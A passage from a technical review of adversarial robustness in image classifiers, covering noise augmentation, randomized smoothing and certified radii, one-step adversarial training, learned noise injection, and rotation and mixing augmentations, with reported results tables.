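
Noise augmentation works directly on the probabilistic measure. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on it, and once the terms in their formula are collected, the bound becomes

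$$\text{PR}(x) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\text{noise}}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that any misclassified input can have. The numerator is exactly what noise augmentation minimises. With the usual loss, $L_{\min}$ is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because a network that picks the wrong class gives the right one a probability of at most one half. An average loss in noise of 0.07 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 90%. It guarantees nothing about the worst case.

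The two measures came apart sharply in their experiments. The table shows ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with probabilistic robustness at two perturbation scales.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PR, scale 0.1 | PR, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| One-step attacks | 87.2% | 0.01% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
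| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The network trained on one-step attacks withstood 89% of random perturbations at the smaller scale but almost no PGD attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Wang and others, training on random perturbations also improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero. Training against PGD improved both measures.

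Their own method generates attacked pictures by mixing gradient steps with noise, and gives less weight to the pictures with the highest loss. At the larger scale, it gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training but lost 13 points under attack. They prove that with enough attacked copies of each picture and the full weighting, the method's updates would approach the average gradient over Gaussian noise, so it would become noise augmentation. In practice, they make one copy per picture and greatly weaken the weighting. In their example setting, a picture whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5% less weight, so the method stays close to adversarial training.

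Any wrong label counts as a failure in their measure of robustness and in the other accuracies in these comparisons. High accuracy against targeted attacks alone would be weaker evidence that a noise-trained network is safe.

### Noise in the directions that attacks use

Noise might give more protection if more of it pointed in the directions that attacks use. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such noise. They took the idea from the brain, whose responses to the same image vary from one time to the next in a correlated way.

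They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded the activity of its second layer for each clean picture, $h$, and for an attacked copy, $h'$. The covariance matrix of the differences,

$$C = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(h' - h),$$

records which combinations of units the attack tends to move together, and the constant $a$ sets the overall strength. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. The noise stays on at test time, so this is not noise augmentation alone.

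For comparison, they tried noise that varied in strength between units but had no correlations, and noise that was the same for every unit. All three kinds of noise had the same average strength. The table shows accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16.

| Attack | Correlated noise | Different strength per unit | Same strength for all | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
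| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Against PGD, the network kept about four times as much accuracy with correlated noise as with the same amount of even noise. When Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from pictures with Gaussian noise rather than from attacks, the network did almost as well against weak attacks (69% accuracy instead of 72% under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04) and somewhat better against strong ones. So the advantage may come less from copying the attacker than from how the layer responds to disturbances in general.

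Adversarial training still did better than correlated noise. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, an adversarially trained network had 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the images in training and at test time was about as good as correlated noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones.

These figures may be too high. Noise inside a network makes its gradients less reliable, and the attacks came from a standard software library, so an attack adapted to the noise might find more errors. Fashion-MNIST is also an easy dataset. The network lost more accuracy on clean images as the noise got stronger.

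## What does noise add at test time or inside adversarial training?

A noise-trained network used in the ordinary way gives one answer per picture, and an attacker only has to change that answer. Randomised smoothing adds noise at test time as well. It runs many noisy copies of a picture through the network and returns the majority label, so the attacker has to swing a vote. Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to build PixelDP, the first ImageNet classifier with provable robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then worked out exactly how large a change the vote is sure to withstand. Their method has four steps:

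1. Train a network, the base classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify a new picture, make many copies of it with fresh noise of the same strength, and let the network label each copy.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
4. To certify the answer, use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to count how often the network gives it. From this count, calculate a lower limit on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence, and convert that limit into a distance.

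Write $p_A$ for the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result of the vote. This distance is the certified radius. For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. The two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each.

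The theorem uses the true vote shares, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network, so the radius is calculated from a lower limit on $p_A$ instead. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, that limit is about 0.989, and the radius shrinks only from 1.16 to 1.15. If 99 out of 100 copies get it, the limit is about 0.91 and the radius is 0.67.

### Why the vote can withstand an attack

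An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The network still gives the same answer at each point, so the vote changes only because the noisy copies land on some points more often and others less often. The theorem uses only the vote shares at $x$, so proving it requires finding the network with those shares that would lose the most votes.

The shift most favours points far out in the direction of $\delta$. A network therefore loses the most votes if all its wrong answers lie there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two distributions. After the shift, this worst-case network still gives the winning label to a share of

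$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the copies. In the example, this share falls from 99% to 91% for a perturbation of length 0.5, to 63% for length 1, and to 50% for length 1.16. The runner-up's share can meanwhile rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Setting the two shares equal gives the formula for $R$.

The half-space formula for the distance to the nearest error has the same form, but it assumes a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

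Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation some network with the same shares would change its answer. A particular network may still withstand perturbations far longer than its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote never changes, however large the perturbation, but whose certified radius is close to zero.

### Training and voting do different jobs

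The theorem holds however the network was trained, but the vote is useful only if the network usually recognises noisy copies, and a network trained on clean pictures does not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for Lécuyer and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, with Laplace noise and an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, meaning that the absolute changes to a picture sum to at most 0.5. Training with noise raised certified accuracy from 10.6%, about the same as guessing, to 55.7%. Cohen and colleagues found that the noise in training should match the noise in the vote, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

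The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base classifier. For example, Sanyal and colleagues described a classifier that an attacker can fool only by hitting a mislabelled training point exactly. A noisy copy of an input has no chance of landing on such a point, so these points don't affect the vote. Voting can therefore remove small regions of wrong answers, including those left by memorised labels.

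Voting never changes the answer of a linear classifier with two classes, because more than half of the noisy copies always fall on the same side of the flat boundary as the picture. The certified radius is the distance from the picture to the boundary, and only training can increase it.

Two ResNet-50 networks trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ give a rough idea of what voting adds on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues' network, which classified each picture once, had 49% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, while Cohen and colleagues' voting classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 46% at a budget of 0.5. The training methods differed, so voting may not explain the whole gap. Clean accuracy was 57% with voting and 75% without it.

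### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Unlike robust accuracy under PGD, it is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within that radius, apart from a small chance of error in counting the votes. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
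|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes pictures harder to recognise. The zeros come from the limited number of copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, no picture can have a certified radius above 0.95.

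SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, later improved the base classifier by adversarially training it on attacks against the vote. Combining noise with adversarial training in this way raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 57.6%, or to 63.4% with extra training data.

Denoised smoothing, also by Salman and colleagues, avoids retraining the classifier. A separate network removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned picture. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier.

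The early denoisers were not good enough to match networks trained on noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with an existing diffusion model, already trained to remove Gaussian noise. They matched the model's noise setting to $\sigma$ and ran a single denoising step. Classifiers were more accurate on pictures cleaned this way than on pictures cleaned in the usual many steps, each of which adds a little new noise.

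In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose the noise level separately for each picture. The theorem assumes the noise level stays the same wherever the attacker moves the picture, so they used a second smoothed network to choose the level and certify that the choice would not change. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

The table compares certified accuracy for these methods. The ensemble, by Horváth and colleagues, combines several smoothed networks.

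| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 22% | 2% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 61% | 43% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Early denoiser (2020) | 56% | 41% | 33% | 14% | – |
| Ensemble (2022) | 70.6% | 60.4% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
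| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 57.5% | 45.3% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The diffusion model helped most at small radii. On ImageNet at radius 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of pictures, fewer than the 23.4% certified by the best earlier method they list. Some of the gain at small radii probably comes from the classifiers, which were larger than Cohen and colleagues' and were trained on extra data. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures also come from a classifier they trained further on denoised pictures. Without that step, they certified 76.7% and 63.0%.

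On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues compared their method, which varies the noise, with the diffusion method at a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5. The fixed-noise method certified more pictures at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but none at radius 2, where their method certified 17%. The advantage of varying the noise is therefore that a single classifier can cover both small and large radii.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, report a larger improvement at intermediate radii. They clean pictures with a diffusion model, then smooth the classifier's answers around each cleaned picture. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, this certified 53.0% of pictures, compared with 36.0% for the best of their eight baselines.

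Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim new records for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They start from the denoiser's mistakes. If the noise added to picture $x$ is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the denoiser estimates it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$, the cleaned picture is

$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

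Any error in the estimate remains in the picture, and stronger noise makes the error larger, so the classifier has to label pictures unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a procedure similar to PGD to find noise that leads to especially harmful errors, and train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. These figures aren't comparable with the ℓ2 results, because an ℓ1 limit allows fewer changes than an ℓ2 limit of the same size. The method replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on how accurate that approximation is.

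### What the guarantee costs

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training another network to predict the vote shares. Even with 10,000 copies per picture and newer hardware, Sun and colleagues' method still took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

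Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of pictures, but abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can make it abstain more often, even within the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% per picture in these experiments. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee. It instead uses networks that limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

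Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, even with a good denoiser. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate without smoothing. With smoothing, its accuracy fell to 82.8% at the lowest of three noise levels, 77.1% at the middle one and 60.0% at the highest.

The guarantee is weakest against ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker who can change each of $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ can make a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees safety only up to

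$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of pictures at 1.75. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of one brightness step, while the usual budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1. A more careful calculation from the same vote shares can't increase this coverage, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the region those shares guarantee is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

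Higher resolution does not have to weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee. If a picture's width and height double, a classifier can average each block of four pixels before labelling the picture. Averaging halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice as much, and Cohen and colleagues show that its certified radius doubles. Since $\sqrt d$ also doubles, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. In practice, researchers have used similar noise levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the ImageNet guarantees are much smaller per pixel.

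The theorem applies to numerical inputs, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who rewrites a language model's prompt. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language-model system by adding noise to numerical measurements of network traffic. In four tests with $\sigma = 0.25$, the vote withstood attacks on between 91.4% and 100% of the inputs it had classified correctly, while certified accuracy was between 59.4% and 81.7%. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative statistical bound based on only 200 samples. But the attacks were designed on a different model and then transferred, so direct attacks might have succeeded more often. The result is consistent with the guarantee but gives little evidence about how smoothing would work for prompts.

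### Noise can stop one-step adversarial training from failing

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every extra attack step requires another gradient calculation. Each update to the weights takes eight gradient calculations with a seven-step attack, compared with two for a one-step attack. But training on one-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with several steps while still resisting the one-step attack. This seems to have happened to the network that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained on one-step attacks, which had 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gap in robustness between training and test pictures.

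A one-step attack works well only if the loss rises fairly steadily in the direction of the gradient. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss has a sharp peak along that direction, so a full step can overshoot the changes to the input that raise the loss most. Training then no longer includes the examples the network most needs to learn from.

Wong and colleagues tried to prevent this with RS-FGSM, which starts the one-step attack from a random point inside the budget and clips the result to stay within it. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found that RS-FGSM still failed at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN.

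They argue that clipping makes the noise and the attack share one budget. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps, the noise has raised a pixel value by 6, and the attack raises it by another 8. Clipping reduces the total from 14 to 8, which leaves only 2 steps of the attack. The more noise there is, the more the training picture resembles one with random noise alone.

Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as a change to the training picture and not as part of the attack. It draws noise $\eta$ uniformly from between $-k$ and $k$ for each pixel value, then takes a full attack step from the noisy picture:

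$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big).$$

The noise limit is usually $k = 2\varepsilon$, and the training picture is not clipped to stay close to the original. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the noise can change a pixel value by up to 16/255 and the attack by another 8/255, so each pixel value can differ from the original by up to 24/255.

De Jorge and colleagues tested networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, at budgets of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 12/255 on SVHN. N-FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting on all three datasets. It matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of GradAlign, an earlier method that adds a penalty to keep the loss close to linear, and it trained three times as fast. Both the strong noise and the lack of clipping mattered. With less noise, training failed at larger budgets, and with clipping, robust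 accuracy at 8/255 dropped significantly.

The result also casts doubt on an earlier explanation of why a random start helps, because N-FGSM's perturbations are longer on average than those of RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who developed GradAlign, had suggested that a random start mainly shortens the perturbations, which keeps them where the loss is nearly linear. De Jorge and colleagues found no sharp peak in the loss after N-FGSM training and suggest that strong noise smooths the loss, much like the gradient penalty that Bishop derived. Such smoothing gives only modest protection on its own, but here it seems to be enough to keep a one-step attack useful for training.

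### Learning how much noise to add

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, put the noise inside the network and let training decide its strength. In their main version, each weight $v$ in layer $l$ becomes

$$\hat v = v + \alpha_l\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_l^2),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha_l$ is a number that the network learns for that layer. The network draws new noise every time it runs, including at test time, but it answers once and does not take a vote. The method therefore has no certified radius.

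They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with seven steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training with learned noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, without noise when making the attacks | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, with noise when making the attacks | 84.9% | 45.9% |

Ordinary training nearly eliminated the noise, reducing every $\alpha_l$ from its initial 0.25 to less than 0.01, because noise made the training pictures harder to fit. Adversarial training kept substantial noise in some of the early layers. He et al. report that the full method beat PGD training alone by 1.1 percentage points on clean pictures and 6.8 under attack.

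Some of the gain under attack may come from gradient masking, since random weights make the gradient less reliable. He and colleagues argue that the method instead works as a regulariser, citing the improvement in clean accuracy. But masking need not change any of a network's answers, so clean accuracy is a weak test for it. A stronger attack would average the gradient over many draws of the noise at each step and take many more than seven steps, so 45.9% is best read as an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy.

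## Do rotations, crops and image mixing help against attacks?

Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped or flipped pictures, and some also train on rotated pictures or mixtures of two pictures. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker can do. One attacker might rotate or shift the whole picture, for example by moving the camera, while another might change pixel values within a small budget. These two threats hardly overlap. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks harmless to a person, but it turns some black pixels white along sharp vertical edges, a much larger change than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

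### Attackers who rotate or shift the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle $\theta$ and two shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

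$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v .$$

With so few choices, the researchers could test every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. This gives 775 versions of each picture, and a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies every version correctly.

The study compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Random augmentation rotates and shifts each training picture at random. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The study also tested voting, in which the network classifies several randomly transformed copies of a test picture and returns the most common label.

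| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | One random transformation | Worst of the grid | Worst of the grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
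| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Random augmentation worked very well on MNIST and fairly well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 10. Worst-of-10 training did better on all three datasets and kept clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training. The ordinary ImageNet network had already trained on random crops, which gave it some protection. When trained without them, it had a worst-case accuracy of 16.5%.

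Random transformations are a much better guide to the worst case than random noise is, because each transformation is set by only three numbers, which leaves little room for changes to cancel out. Random tries also work well because, on many pictures, a large share of transformations fool the network. If a fifth of them do, ten random tries will find at least one 89% of the time. Ten random tries per picture lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 20.1%.

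Gradient ascent was a much weaker attack than grid search. After Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 steps of it on the angle and shifts, the same network still classified 62.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 2.8% under grid search. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient ascent gets stuck on them. Testing a defence against rotations only with gradient attacks may therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

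Voting helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy to 80.4%, because that network often misclassifies the transformed copies. The highest worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.5%, came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels, a wider range than the attacker could use. Unlike randomised smoothing, this voting method does not guarantee robustness.

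Some of what the networks learned was specific to how the program rotated the pictures. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which the program normally filled with black. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 59.9% worst-case accuracy with black corners, but only 40.6% when the program filled them with a mirror image of the picture.

Adversarial training on pixel changes does not protect against rotations. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 6.0% worst-case accuracy on the grid. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack, the loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

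Larger models trained on far more pictures still have this weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested several models on shifts of a single pixel. DINOv2, the most accurate of them, scored below 63% when an attacker chose the shift. Another model was guaranteed by design to give the same answer under cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. It was also far from robust, presumably because a real shift brings new content into the picture.

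### Rotation training and pixel attacks

Rotation training alone gives no useful protection against an attacker who changes pixels. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary test pictures, randomly rotated ones, and ones attacked using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

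| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| With rotations, then adversarial without them | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, then ordinary with rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
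| Adversarial, with both difficulties rising in stages | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

Both ordinary networks fail almost completely at this budget, so these rows can't show whether rotations made the network easier to attack. Kamath and colleagues tested smaller budgets and found that networks became steadily easier to attack as the range of training rotations widened. The average distance from a test picture to the decision boundary also shrank. They found the same pattern with shifts, and in networks with built-in rotational symmetry.

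Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* repeats this comparison with longer attacks. With 100 steps, the network trained without rotations scored about 43% and the one trained with them about 33%, so the gap does not come from a weak attack.

But clean accuracy fell even further, by more than 25 points. Under PGD, the network trained without rotations still recognised about 56% of the pictures it had classified correctly without an attack, and the network trained with rotations recognised 60%. Much of the loss may therefore come from the harder task, since a network of the same size had to recognise every object at every angle. Few photographs are upside down, so a narrower range of rotations would probably reduce accuracy less.

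Training a network first for one kind of robustness and then for the other failed, because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by increasing the range of rotations and the attack budget together, in stages. Their network scored about 3 points higher under PGD and 8 points higher on rotated pictures than one trained on both at full strength from the start.

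They also report the reverse trade-off, in which networks trained against larger pixel changes became more likely to change their answer when a picture was rotated. The table shows little sign of this. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than a point, even though it lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points.

### Why the two kinds of robustness may conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses a simple model to show how resisting shifts of a picture could conflict with resisting small pixel changes. Each picture has one strong feature in a known place and many weak features spread over the rest. An attacker who makes small changes to every pixel can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, so a classifier should rely on the strong feature. An attacker who can shift the picture by up to 3 pixels in each direction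 can move the strong feature to any of 49 places and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those 49 places and using the weak features elsewhere, but then the pixel attacker can fool it. The paper proves that a classifier can hardly resist both attacks in this task.

Kamath and colleagues prove a related result for random rotations. Their strong feature sits at the centre of the picture, where rotation does not move it, and agrees with the label with probability $p$. There are $d$ weak features, which together identify the label about 97% of the time if the classifier knows the orientation. An ℓ∞ budget of $4/\sqrt d$ is enough to reverse them all. If a classifier's accuracy on rotated pictures is $a$, then

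$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,a .$$

With $p = 0.6$, a classifier that gets 90% of rotated pictures right can get at most 40% right under attack. One that uses only the central feature gets 60% right in both cases. But the same limit holds if $a$ is accuracy on unrotated pictures. The theorem therefore describes how relying on weak, non-robust features limits accuracy under attack, and does not show that learning to handle rotations causes that limit.

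*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason that does depend on the transformation. A linear classifier whose score never changes under cyclic shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. Suppose one class is a white dot on a grey square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the other is a black dot in the same place. The dots differ from the grey by 0.5, so an ordinary linear classifier can put its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from each picture. The shift-invariant classifier can use only the tiny difference in average brightness, so its boundary is 32 times closer, at about 0.016. Deep networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues show that very wide ones have linear boundaries in some simple cases.

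These arguments concern networks that learn to ignore position or orientation. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to recognise orientation. They turned pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, had the network identify the angle as an extra task during adversarial training, and reported that this improved robust accuracy. To tell which way up a dog is, a network probably needs large, visible shapes such as the head and legs, so the task could favour robust features. Rotation augmentation, by contrast, rewards the network only for giving the same answer at every angle.

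### Crops and mixing without adversarial training

Newer forms of augmentation cover or combine pictures. Cutout blanks out a patch of a picture, and CutMix fills the patch with part of another picture. MixUp blends two whole pictures and their labels in the same proportion.

Eghbalzadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* that earlier tests of these methods had always also included classical augmentation, so nobody could tell which had helped. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and in combination, and varied the share of altered pictures from 10% to 100%. Their classical augmentation randomly combined crops, flips, rotations and moderate changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation.

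Used alone, MixUp and CutMix made networks clearly easier to attack than training without augmentation did, and the effect grew with the share of altered pictures. Cutout made them slightly easier to attack. Classical augmentation made them harder to attack, and so did every combination that included it.

Eghbalzadeh and colleagues compared classical augmentation with none at all. Kamath and colleagues started with CIFAR-10 networks that already trained on crops and flips, and tested what happened as rotations became more extreme. These different baselines may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Mild augmentation may well help a little while extreme rotations do harm.

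The benefit is also small in absolute terms. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 for their main comparisons because larger attacks hid the differences. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every CIFAR-10 network in their plots has an error rate above 99%.

They suggest that the harmful methods produce pictures with misleading patterns. To test this, they compared augmented pictures with the robust and non-robust datasets that Ilyas and colleagues built. The nearest neighbour was a non-robust picture for 53.7% of CutMix pictures and 52.8% of MixUp pictures, but only 13.4% of classically augmented ones. However, CutMix pictures were also the most likely to be nearest to a robust picture (30.1%, compared with 8.8% for classical augmentation). The measure may partly reflect how little the mixed pictures resemble one another.

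### Crops and mixing with adversarial training

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has a standard padding and cropping step, which adds a 4-pixel border to each image and cuts out a random square of the original size. Rice and colleagues found that adding Cutout or MixUp reduced robust overfitting but did not beat early stopping alone. Two other groups also found no benefit from further augmentation.

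Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a clear gain by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the network's current weights $\theta$, the program keeps a running average $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The averaged weights then classify the test pictures. With $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a large network, WRN-28-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The test combines AutoAttack with attacks aimed at each wrong class.

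| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

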